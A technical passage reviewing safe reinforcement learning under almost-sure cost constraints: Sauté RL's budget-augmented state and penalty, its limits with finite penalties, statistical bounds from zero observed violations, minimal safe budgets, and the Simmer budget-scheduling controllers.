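- The set of actions is compact, as when each motor accepts any force between two fixed limits.
- The transitions are weakly continuous. A tiny change in the state, budget or action must have only a tiny effect on the expected value of any bounded, continuous function of what comes next.

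Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation holds for every finite n, so the best value obtainable from a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value expected afterward. An optimal policy then needs only the original state and z. The theorem also states that the optimal values converge steadily to those of the problem with an infinite penalty as n increases.

Theorem 3 shows that if a policy is optimal for the infinite-penalty problem and has a finite expected cost, it is also optimal for the almost-surely constrained problem. Any positive probability of overspending would make the expected cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost must be almost surely safe. The optimal policy also minimizes the same task cost as in the constrained problem.

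Sootla and colleagues call the assumptions mild, but the continuity assumption excludes a common type of safety cost. In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is 1 just inside a hazard and 0 just outside it, so an arbitrarily small change in position can change the next z by 1, which violates the assumption as stated. The assumption is plausible for their pendulum tasks, where the cost rises gradually from zero at the edge of the unsafe region.

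### What a finite penalty leaves open

The theorems guarantee almost-sure safety only for the infinite penalty, while the algorithms train with a finite one. Suppose that the robot has used up its budget and has one last decision to make. It can stop and earn nothing, or do another job that earns 1 but causes damage with a probability of 0.001. With a penalty of n = 200, the expected reward of the job is

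0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 200 = 0.799.

The optimal policy for the Sauté reward therefore takes the job, although this breaks the almost-sure constraint. If the probability of damage is p, the policy takes the job whenever n is less than (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 999 here, but it would be 999,999 for a one-in-a-million risk. Nobody can tell whether n is large enough without knowing the smallest probability of damage.

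In some tasks, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy almost surely safe. Suppose the robot, again with an empty budget, chooses a speed a between 0 and 1. It earns √a and then damages something with probability a, in which case it receives −n. The expected total, √a − n·a, is highest at a = 1/(4n²), so the best policy causes a violation in one trajectory out of 400 with n = 10, and in one out of 160,000 with n = 200. Only a speed of zero is almost surely safe. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the best expected total, 1/(4n), converges to the safe policy's value of zero as n grows. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with a large n may not approximate the safe solution well in some settings.

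The penalty is also the same however far the agent goes over budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, citing a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, point out that this may give the agent little information about how to improve. Once z is negative, every action earns −n, so the agent has no reason to avoid further damage, though it may have a reason to end the episode. Jiang and colleagues instead deduct a penalty proportional to the cost. When the robot goes over its budget of 5, it loses 6λ for the 6 units incurred so far, and then λ for each further unit (leaving out discounting). A trajectory with a cost of 50 therefore receives a much larger penalty than one with a cost of 6. Moghimi and Ávila Pires consider this more principled, but note that deducting the penalty for the whole history in one step creates a sharp jump in the reward, which the agent's value estimates have to reproduce.

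Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid the jump. They study tasks that never end, with a limit on the long-run average. Their added state z starts at zero and measures the violation so far, so it has the opposite sign from Sauté's. If z′ is its next value, the agent receives

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

The function Φ is zero for negative z, then rises quadratically and finally linearly. Its slope is bounded, so no single step can bring a very large penalty. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final z. The total penalty therefore depends on the size of the final violation.

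For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation after T steps grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per step tends to zero. This is weaker than an almost-sure limit on each trajectory, because their method lets staying below the limit later offset earlier violations.

### The objection from dynamic programming

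Moghimi and Ávila Pires also argue that the almost-sure constraint can cause problems for dynamic programming, and probably for established deep reinforcement learning methods. Dynamic programming finds a policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly and choosing an action in each state that is best under the current values. Their evidence is a counterexample by Ávila Pires and colleagues.

An agent has one state, where it can work for a reward of 1 or idle for a reward of 0. A policy scores 1 if its discounted total reward is positive and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always works has a total of 10 and scores 1. If it idles for one step and then works forever, its total is 9 and it still scores 1. Idling now is therefore as good as working now, provided that the agent works later, so dynamic programming may select idling. But the agent faces the same choice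 at the next step. If it idles every time, its total and score are both 0, even though it would score 1 if it idled for any finite number of steps and then worked forever.

This failure does not occur in Sauté with a finite penalty. Sauté adds up rewards step by step, so one step of idling would lower the total from 10 to 9, and there would be no tie. More generally, when rewards are bounded and discounted, what happens after step k affects the total less and less as k grows, so the value cannot suddenly drop in the limit as the counterexample's score does. The objection therefore doesn't refute Theorem 2, which covers finite n.

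*Sauté RL* acknowledges in its appendix that the Bellman equation may fail when the penalty is infinite, unless further assumptions hold. The proof relies on mathematical results that require, among other conditions, that some policy has a finite cost from every state. With an infinite penalty, no policy has a finite cost once z is negative. Dynamic programming can therefore reliably solve only the problem with a finite penalty, whose solution may not be almost surely safe.

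A very large penalty can also make learning harder. With n = 200, a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, a state with negative z has a value of −20,000. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, no state can have a value above 100. The neural network that estimates these values has to represent a steep drop at z = 0.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires' other criticism is that Sauté mixes two discount factors, γ_s for the budget and γ_r for the reshaped reward. Theorem 2 does not require them to be equal, since γ_s affects only how z changes and γ_r only how rewards add up. But unequal factors can weaken a finite penalty. With γ_r = 0.99, a single penalty of 200 that comes 530 steps later counts for less than a reward of 1 now. An agent may therefore accept a small gain that makes a violation unavoidable much later, even if γ_s is 1 and the budget counts both steps equally. Moghimi and Ávila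 Pires' own agent also combines an undiscounted budget with discounted returns, because this worked better in their tests. They list its theoretical justification as an open question.

### The experiments of 2022

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each resulting policy on 100 trajectories (25 for PETS). They used four kinds of task:

- swinging a pendulum up, with a budget of 30
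- balancing a double pendulum, with a budget of 40
- reaching for a target with a robot arm near an unsafe region, with a budget of 10
- driving a point or car robot to a goal in a modified Safety Gym environment, with a budget of 20

The Safety Gym environment had one unsafe region in a fixed place. Sootla and colleagues chose this over the usual random layouts to avoid situations where no policy could satisfy the constraint.

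On the pendulum swing-up, no evaluation trajectory of Sauté PPO, Sauté TRPO or Sauté SAC exceeded the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO had some violating trajectories. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, though zero violations in 500 trajectories is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. The two model-based algorithms also stayed within budget but lost some task performance. Most of the remaining experiments used TRPO, because the Sauté and Lagrangian versions differed less in task performance with TRPO than with PPO or SAC.

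On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely, and some of their trajectories resembled those of unconstrained TRPO. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results. Results on the robot arm were similar.

The results in Safety Gym were less clean. A few Sauté trajectories went over budget, and in a few others the robot stayed safe but did poorly at the task, which lowered the average reward. In a separate comparison, Sootla and colleagues reported costs from trajectories collected during training, without specifying the stage of training:

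| Method | Point: mean cost | Point: 90th percentile | Point: 99th percentile | Car: mean cost | Car: 90th percentile | Car: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 16.2 | 52 | 55 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.2 | 52 | 55 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 18.2 | 52 | 60 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 17.9 | 52 | 58 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with CVaR limit | 0.9 | 0 | 33 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
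| Sauté TRPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All the mean costs were below 20, but with the average-constrained methods, at least one trajectory in ten had a cost of about 50 or more. Sauté TRPO had a lower mean reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, at 2.77 versus 2.96 with the point robot and 2.81 versus 2.91 with the car.

Some trajectories can violate the constraint even when the 99th percentile of cost is within the budget. For the car, Sauté TRPO's mean cost was 0.22, although at most 1% of trajectories had any cost. Those trajectories must have had an average cost of at least 22, so some exceeded the budget of 20.

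The comparison also somewhat favors Sauté. Sootla and colleagues set the Safety Gym budget at about the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a limit on average cost required hardly any change in behavior. The high costs of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are therefore not failures by the standard these methods are designed to meet. The appendix also reports that, for the main Safety Gym experiments, Sootla and colleagues searched for good settings for Sauté TRPO but used default settings for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They did search for better TRPO-Lagrangian settings on the double pendulum and the robot arm.

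Sootla and colleagues set α = 0.01 for the CVaR baseline. Under their paper's formal definition, given earlier with α = 0.99, this would mean averaging over the worst 99% of trajectories, which is almost the ordinary mean. Their code instead averages the worst α of the sampled costs, so the baseline limits the mean of the worst 1%, a much stricter condition. The baseline was fairly competitive with Sauté in Safety Gym but failed on the robot arm.

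### Removing parts of the method and changing the penalty

Sootla and colleagues also tested what each part of Sauté contributes. On the double pendulum, an agent with the safety state but no penalty behaved much like unconstrained TRPO. An agent with the penalty but no safety state had low costs but did much worse at the task, apparently because it left part of its budget unused as a safety margin. On the pendulum swing-up, removing the safety state did little harm, because all trajectories start from nearly the same position and have similar budgets remaining at any given time. Sootla and colleagues note that testing only on tasks like this would make it easy to overlook the importance of the safety state.

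They also varied the penalty on the double pendulum, where n was normally 200 and the budget was 40:

| Penalty n | Mean task reward | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even n = 0 discourages overspending, because an agent that exceeds the budget gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Sootla and colleagues report that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers. They attribute the additional outliers to numerical problems, since ordinary task rewards were between 0 and 1. The table cannot show this effect because the 95th percentile is below 40 in every row and the violations are in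 the remaining 5% of trajectories.

### Changing the budget after training

Because the budget is the starting value of z, a user can change it without retraining the policy. Sootla and colleagues trained double-pendulum policies with a budget of 60 and then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies performed similarly to policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outlying trajectories. Policies trained with a random starting budget between 5 and 100 satisfied the new constraints more reliably.

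Moghimi and Ávila Pires obtained a less favorable result with their own method on the simulated car. At a budget of 25, an agent trained with random starting budgets had a higher mean reward than one trained only for that budget (33.3 versus 30.1), but it also went over budget more often (9.4% of runs versus 0.7%). A policy that works with many budgets may therefore be less reliable at any one of them.

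Sootla and colleagues did not test Sauté with several constraints at once. Each constraint would add another input, and a larger state space generally requires more training data, so they expect that a Lagrangian method can sometimes learn from fewer samples.

The wrapper also does not prevent an agent from overspending while it learns, because it only changes the reward the agent receives afterward. If the robot starts out repeating its job with probability 0.9 whatever its remaining budget, 53% of its first trajectories exceed the budget of 5, as they would with PPO-Lagrangian. *Sauté RL* states that the method "does not currently address the problem of constraint violation during training." Sootla and colleagues later tried to reduce these violations by lowering the budget early in training.

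## Counting violations instead of estimating a cost statistic

In the paper that introduced Simmer, their method for lowering the budget early in training, Sootla and colleagues write the general constraint on a trajectory's leftover budget, Z = d − C, as

g(Z) ≥ 0,

where g is a statistic, a single number that summarizes how Z varies between trajectories. The choice of g determines the constraint and what an algorithm has to work out from a batch of trajectories:

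| Constraint | Statistic g(Z) | What the batch provides |
|---|---|---|
| Average-cost | E[Z] | the mean cost |
| CVaR | d − CVaR_α(C) | the mean of the few highest costs |
| Chance | P(Z ≥ 0) − (1 − δ) | the share of trajectories within budget |
| Almost-sure | P(Z ≥ 0) − 1 | any trajectory over budget |

Sootla and colleagues remark that with an almost-sure constraint, an algorithm can aim to reduce the number of violating trajectories and so "avoid estimating the statistic g." Checking a batch for violations does avoid this estimate, but other parts of the algorithm still depend on estimates, and the true violation rate remains uncertain even when a batch contains no violations.

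### What a batch shows

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that computing an expected cost exactly would require infinitely many trajectories, so it can only be estimated. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the cost varies. For the robot with a budget of 5 and the random policy that repeats its job with probability p = 5/6, the cost has a mean of 5 and a variance of p/(1 − p)² = 30, so the standard deviation is about 5.5. The mean of 100 trajectories then has a standard error of 0.55, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.1. If the true mean were 6, or 20% over the limit, about 6% of such batches would still have a mean of 5 or less. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, reducing it to ±0.1 takes about 11,500 trajectories.

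CVaR is harder to estimate because it depends only on the worst trajectories. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the mean cost of the worst 10%, using the 10 highest-cost trajectories out of 100. For the worst 1%, a batch of 100 provides only one value. Under the robot's random policy, the true mean of the worst 1% is about 30, but the highest cost in a batch of 100 falls between 19 and 41 in nine batches out of ten.

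Identifying a violation requires no such margin. A single trajectory with a cost of 6 exceeds the budget of 5, which proves that the policy is not almost surely safe. The random policy exceeds the budget in 33% of trajectories, so ten trajectories have a 98% chance of including at least one violation. Those ten trajectories would give the mean cost only to within about ±3.4.

Counting also suits training, because the fraction of violating trajectories can be computed exactly from the trajectories that took place. An average-cost constraint applies to each policy's expected cost, which the algorithm has to estimate from a fresh batch every time the policy changes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines safety during learning to mean that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit, but this does not limit the number of violating trajectories.

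The mean cost and the CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 10% of trajectories, don't determine the number of violations either. In an example by Tetteh and Fleming, 90 trajectories have no cost and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, the CVaR is 100, and ten trajectories exceed the budget of 25. If one trajectory had a cost of 1,000 and the other 99 had none, the mean and CVaR would be unchanged, but only one trajectory would exceed the budget. In their tests on a task where a point robot drives to a goal, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, and a CVaR of 139. Some trajectories must have exceeded the budget, but these figures don't show how many.

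### The maximum and the mean

For an almost-sure constraint, Sootla and colleagues replace the batch's mean cost with its highest cost, which they consider simpler to work with. A batch's mean can be above or below the true mean, but its highest cost can only err by being too low, because it cannot exceed the highest cost the policy can produce. A batch maximum above the budget therefore proves that the policy can violate the constraint, but a maximum below the budget doesn't prove that the policy always satisfies it.

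Suppose a policy has a cost of 8 in 0.5% of trajectories and no cost in the rest, and the budget is 5. In batches of 100, the maximum cost is 0 about 61% of the time and 8 otherwise, so the same policy can look safe in one batch and unsafe in the next. In batches of 1,000, the maximum is 8 more than 99% of the time. Maximums from batches of different sizes therefore can't be compared.

The maximum cost also doesn't measure how many trajectories violate the constraint. Thirty trajectories with a cost of 6 give a lower maximum than one trajectory with a cost of 12. Simmer's controller nevertheless uses the highest cost in each batch, a statistic that doesn't require averaging.

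### What the algorithm still estimates

PPO uses a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward from the current state. A Lagrangian version needs a second critic for the safety cost, as Sootla and colleagues note in *Sauté RL*, and errors in that critic can be dangerous. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key factor in constraint violations during training.

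Sauté PPO has no cost critic. Its remaining critic predicts the expected penalized reward, which depends on how likely the agent is to overspend, so it can make a similar mistake. Take again the robot with an empty budget, which can earn 1 from one last job that causes damage with a probability of 0.001. With a penalty of 10,000, the job's expected reward is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −9,

so the robot should stop. But if a batch contains 100 attempts at the job, there is a 90% chance that none causes damage, and the average reward is then 1. If one attempt does cause damage, the average is −99. A critic that learns from many batches can smooth out these swings, but until it has seen some damage, the data favor taking the job. Raising the penalty doesn't help in batches without damage and makes the estimates in the others more extreme.

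### What zero violations show

If a policy violates the constraint with probability p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent trajectories is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a policy commits no violations in 100 trajectories, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trajectories without a violation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

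Medical researchers use the same approximation, the rule of three, for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against inferring from zero observed events that a treatment does not cause the effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The corresponding question in reinforcement learning is what the cost function measures. If only collisions with people incur cost, a robot can scratch furniture without any violation being recorded.

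*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that also covers batches with some violations. For k violations in n trajectories, the upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time. One violation in 100 trajectories gives a bound of about 4.7%. The usual normal approximation puts a margin of 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n) around the observed rate q. When q is zero, the margin is also zero, so even ten trajectories without a violation would count as proof of perfect safety. GS and colleagues reject such approximations for safety guarantees because they are unreliable near zero.

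In one test by GS and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian completed 10,000 trajectories without exceeding a budget of 100. By the rule of three, its violation rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. After they added a small amount of random noise to the robot's actions, 8 of 10,000 trajectories (0.08%) went over budget. The 0.03% bound therefore applies only to the environment without noise.

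The same test shows that a mean can be much harder to guarantee than a failure rate. The robot's mean cost was 29.7, but GS and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 44.7, even with 10,000 trajectories. Their bound makes very weak assumptions about the distribution of costs, so it has to allow for rare trajectories with very high costs. A bound on the failure rate does not depend on how high those costs are. The robot failed in 0.81% of trajectories, always because it did not complete its task, and the upper bound on that rate was 1.04%.

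Counting only violations can make a policy look safe even if it often fails at its task. Without sensor noise, the robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 80% of trajectories. With noise, it never exceeded the budget in 10,000 trajectories, but it failed at its task in 63% of them. GS and colleagues therefore count a trajectory as a failure if it exceeds the budget or does not achieve the task.

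These bounds also require the trajectories to be independent and to come from one policy. The 0.6% bound given earlier for Sauté PPO's 500 pendulum trajectories therefore applies only to the average violation rate of the five policies tested. Each policy had only 100 trajectories, so any one of them could have a rate of about 3%. Pooling training trajectories causes the same problem because PPO changes the policy after every batch, so a thousand training trajectories without a violation may include only a few from the final policy.

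### The smallest budget that makes an action safe

Testing a finished policy can only bound its violation rate, but an agent that knows which transitions are possible can work out which actions are safe. Castellano and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest budget that makes an action safe when each step causes either 0 or 1 unit of damage. If k(s, a) is this budget for action a in state s, then

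k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is a next state with positive probability, and D is 1 if the transition to it can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over next actions because the agent can choose its action, and the maximum is over next states because the agent cannot choose what the environment does.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route that never causes damage or a shortcut. The shortcut is harmless in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, the robot slides into a ditch, which causes 1 unit of damage, and climbing out causes another. Climbing out needs a budget of 1. The shortcut needs

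max(0, 1 + 1) = 2,

so a robot with a remaining budget of 1 has to take the long route, even though the average damage on the shortcut is only 0.02.

To calculate k for every state and action, the algorithm starts with every k at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. In this example, the first pass gives 1 for both climbing out and the shortcut, the second raises the shortcut's value to 2, and the third changes nothing. Castellano and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the correct values. Starting from zero matters because adding the same number to every k also solves the formula, but makes the budgets larger than necessary.

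### How many samples it takes

The calculation requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent can build the list by trying each action N times in each state and recording what happens. Castellano and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the list is complete if

N ≥ (1/μ) · log(2|S|²|A|/δ).

|S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, μ the smallest positive probability of any transition, and δ the accepted risk of missing one.

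The proof uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. A transition with probability at least μ stays unseen in N tries with probability at most (1 − μ)ᴺ ≤ e^(−μN). Each of the |S||A| state-action pairs can lead to |S| next states, with or without damage, so there are at most 2|S|²|A| transitions to find. The probability of missing at least one is therefore at most 2|S|²|A|·e^(−μN), and solving for N gives the bound.

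With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is

N ≥ 100 × log(1,600,000) ≈ 1,429,

or about 572,000 samples for all 400 combinations. With 1,000 states, N rises only to 1,890, although there are ten times as many combinations to try. If μ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, N rises a hundredfold, to about 143,000.

Castellano and colleagues contrast this with learning a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that takes about

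1 / ((1 − γ)³·ε²)

samples per combination, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million, compared with 1/μ = 100 for detecting transitions in the example. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, but detection has no ε, because a transition is either possible or not.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, find that adding average-cost constraints increases the number of samples needed only by a factor logarithmic in the number of constraints, relative to the best known bounds for unconstrained learning. But the resulting policy satisfies the constraints only to within a chosen accuracy.

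The contrast makes detection look somewhat better than it is, because the two procedures achieve different things. An agent that knows which actions are safe must still estimate rewards to find the best one. Castellano and colleagues argue that this takes fewer samples because the agent only has to search among the safe actions. Detection can also need more samples than estimating a cost statistic. In the example, its advantage disappears when μ falls to about one in a million.

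### Rare transitions, large state spaces and the need for a sampler

Using the bound requires knowing μ, or at least a lower limit for it. Suppose a robot stays on a ledge by repeating an action forever, and each repetition has either no chance of making it fall or a one-in-a-billion chance. The robot never falls if the chance is zero, but otherwise it almost surely falls eventually. A million samples of the action would almost certainly contain no falls in either case.

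*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a general version of this limit. When the requirement is that something unsafe must never happen, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends the result to every requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps. Methods usually avoid the problem by assuming extra knowledge. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier methods that require either the smallest positive transition probability or a list of the possible transitions.

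The problem is less severe if trajectories are short and a small violation rate is acceptable. Over 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step adds at most one in a million to the probability of a violation. An agent can ignore this under a chance constraint of 1%, but not under an almost-sure constraint, which requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

The bound also assumes finitely many states. The point robot in Safety Gym has 46 sensor inputs, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 70 trillion states. With continuous random noise, any exact next position has probability zero, so there is no smallest positive probability μ for the formula. Dividing the space into cells restores a positive μ, but it may be extremely small.

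Finally, Castellano and colleagues assume a sampler, which lets the agent try any action in any state. A simulator that can start from any state provides this, but a physical robot has to reach each state first. Sampling can also be unsafe, since in the case with N = 1,429, an action that always causes damage would cause it 1,429 times before the agent had finished its list. The guarantee therefore covers the safety of the learned policy and does not limit violations during learning.

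With a budget of zero, one unit of damage proves that an action is unsafe in that state, so the agent doesn't have to keep trying it. If every state has at least one harmless action, an agent that never repeats a damaging one incurs damage at most once per state-action pair, or at most 400 times in the example. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, argues that even probability-one guarantees do not require unlimited exploration. The agent has to trade off reward, exposure to unsafe events and the time it takes to detect unsafe actions.

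## Tightening the budget early in training: the Simmer method

An agent that learns by trial and error will usually exceed its budget before it learns not to, but the training procedure affects how often this happens. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* (Sootla et al., NeurIPS 2022) introduces Simmer, a method for reducing violations during training. Simmer gives the agent a strict budget at first, then raises it step by step to the target. It can use the same learning algorithms as Sauté, in which the budget is the starting value of the safety state z in each trajectory.

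### Why start with a small budget

Costs tend to surge early in training, before the agent has learned which actions to avoid. Sootla and colleagues observed that the surge was usually smaller when the budget was smaller. They hypothesize that under a small budget, the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

The repeating robot shows how this could work. Suppose its target budget is 5 and it starts by repeating its job with probability 0.9. If training begins with a budget of 5, the Sauté penalty applies to the 53% of trajectories with at least six repetitions. If training begins with a budget of 1, the penalty applies to the 81% with at least two, and it starts earlier in each of them. PPO therefore gets more evidence against long runs of repetitions. The small budget also leaves a margin for error. A robot that trains with a budget of 2 and makes one repetition too many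 has a cost of 3, which is still within the target.

The robot can still use what it learns under a small budget after the budget goes up. If it starts with a budget of 5 and spends 3, it is in the same state as a robot that starts with 2. It has therefore already practiced the last part of each trajectory and mainly has to learn how to spend the extra amount.

Simmer sets a budget dₖ for each epoch k, which is one round of collecting trajectories and updating the policy. Sootla and colleagues assume that the budgets come from a finite list rising from a starting value to the target, and that the agent can solve the task under each one. The policy trains for only one epoch before the budget may change.

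Choosing the budgets is itself a decision problem. In the version for almost-sure constraints, the aim is to minimize the total amount, summed over all epochs, by which the highest-cost trajectory exceeds the target budget. Sootla and colleagues consider an exact solution infeasible during training, because the policy keeps changing and the costs provide only partial information about what it has learned. A fixed schedule would be simplest, but it cannot react to violations. They therefore propose two heuristics, PI Simmer and Q Simmer.

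### PI Simmer

PI Simmer starts from a schedule of reference budgets, which the user draws up in advance, and adjusts the actual budget with a proportional-integral controller. PID-Lagrangian uses a similar controller to set the penalty weight λ, whereas PI Simmer uses one to set the budget. After each epoch, the controller takes the reference budget bₖ and the highest total cost in the batch, Cₖ, and computes the error

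eₖ = bₖ − Cₖ.

A positive error means that even the costliest trajectory stayed below the reference. The controller then smooths the error to reduce the effect of brief fluctuations:

wₖ = (1 − τ)·wₖ₋₁ + τ·eₖ.

With τ close to 1, the smoothed error w is almost the same as the latest error. With τ close to 0, it changes very slowly. The proposed change to the budget is

vₖ = K_P·wₖ + K_I·(sum of recent w) + K_A·(uₖ₋₁ − vₖ₋₁).

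The proportional term reacts to the current error. On its own it would fade as the error shrank, so the integral term adds a response to the errors of recent epochs. The last term is the anti-windup correction, explained below. Finally, the controller limits the change to at most δ_d in either direction and applies it:

uₖ = clip(vₖ, −δ_d, δ_d), dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + uₖ.

For their pendulum experiments, Sootla and colleagues chose K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.005, K_A = 0.01 and τ = 0.995. Suppose that the budget and its reference are both 20, that all earlier errors were zero, and that the costliest trajectory in the batch has a cost of 30. One update then goes as follows:

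| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 20 − 30 | −10 |
| Smoothed error | 0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × (−10) | −9.95 |
| Proportional term | 0.01 × (−9.95) | −0.0995 |
| Integral term | 0.005 × (−9.95) | −0.0498 |
| Anti-windup term | 0.01 × 0 | 0 |
| Proposed change | −0.0995 − 0.0498 | −0.149 |

If δ_d is at least 0.15, the new budget is about 19.85, so an excess of 10 lowers it by less than 1%. If the highest cost stayed at 30 for ten epochs, the integral term would grow each epoch and the budget would fall to about 16.3. Sootla and colleagues prefer small gains to keep the controller from overreacting to violations.

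Windup happens when the proposed change exceeds the limit δ_d for many epochs, and the integral term keeps growing although the actual change cannot. After ten epochs with an error of −10, the integral term is about −0.5. If the next error is +5, the proportional term is +0.05, so the controller keeps lowering the budget even though costs are below the reference. The anti-windup term counteracts this by feeding back the difference between the actual and the proposed change. With a limit of 0.1 and a proposed change of −0.6, the correction is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is very small, but Sootla and colleagues advise a low K_A because the limit rarely applies in their setting.

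### Does the controller subtract the cost or the leftover budget?

The formulas above differ from the printed ones in one respect. Sootla and colleagues describe the error as the reference budget minus the cost, but their formula subtracts a statistic of the leftover budget (z at the end of the trajectory).

In the example, the leftover budget is 20 − 30 = −10, so the printed formula gives an error of 20 − (−10) = 30. The controller would then raise the budget by about 0.45 after a serious violation. Whenever the reference equals the current budget, this error is d − (d − C) = C, the cost, which is never negative and so could never cause the controller to lower the budget. Only subtracting the cost instead of the leftover budget fits the stated intention of lowering the budget when costs are well above it.

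An independent implementation in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, does the same. Its controller subtracts an observed value from the budget, and the code that connects the controller to the environment passes in the episode cost as that value. The code also divides the starting value of z by the target budget rather than the current one, so a given z always represents the same amount of remaining budget.

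Unlike the paper's main algorithm, OmniSafe's controller compares the cost with the current budget instead of a reference, as does an expanded formula in the appendix of Sootla and colleagues. The user needs no schedule because the budget tends to rise as long as costs stay below it, until it reaches an upper limit. OmniSafe also applies the smoothing weight to the previous error instead of the current one, so copying the paper's value of 0.995 would give very heavy smoothing instead of almost none.

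### Q Simmer

PI Simmer requires the user to decide in advance when the reference budget should rise, whereas Q Simmer learns this during training. With Q Simmer, the user supplies only a list of budgets, such as 20, 25 and 30, and after each epoch a second learning algorithm moves the budget one place up or down the list or leaves it unchanged.

This algorithm uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(d, a) estimating how good action a is at budget d. It gets its own reward, which depends on the gap between the budget d and the highest cost C. A threshold δ, set to 1 in the pendulum experiments, determines what counts as a significant gap:

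| Situation | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not safe: d − C ≤ −δ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Borderline: gap within δ either way | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very safe: d − C ≥ δ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

After taking action a at budget d, receiving reward r and moving to budget d′, the algorithm updates the table by

Q(d, a) ← (1 − l)·Q(d, a) + l·(r + max over b of Q(d′, b)),

with a learning rate l of 0.05. Suppose all values are zero, the budget is 25 and the costliest trajectory has a cost of 32. The gap is −7, so the situation is not safe. Lowering the budget gives that action a value of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, while keeping the budget would give a value of −0.05. The next time the budget is 25, the algorithm will prefer to lower it.

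The controller takes the highest-value action with probability ε = 0.95 and a random action otherwise. Most of the literature uses ε for the probability of the random action, so a reader who assumed that convention would get a controller that acts at random 95% of the time.

The reward table can favor switching back and forth between budgets over staying at one. Suppose the agent overspends with a budget of 30 but stays well below the limit with a budget of 25. A controller that alternates between the two earns 2 every epoch, whether it lowers or raises the budget, while a controller that stays at a budget with borderline costs earns only 1. Sootla and colleagues saw frequent switching between neighboring budgets with some settings, and they smoothed the costs and chose the threshold to limit it.

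### Fewer violating trajectories on the pendulum

Sootla and colleagues compared PI Simmer and Q Simmer with Sauté PPO on the pendulum swing-up task. The agent incurs cost while the pole is in a certain range of angles, which encourages it to swing the pole up from the other side. Both Simmer methods produced significantly fewer violating trajectories than Sauté PPO. Their violations spiked at the start and then stayed low, although individual trajectories still went over budget.

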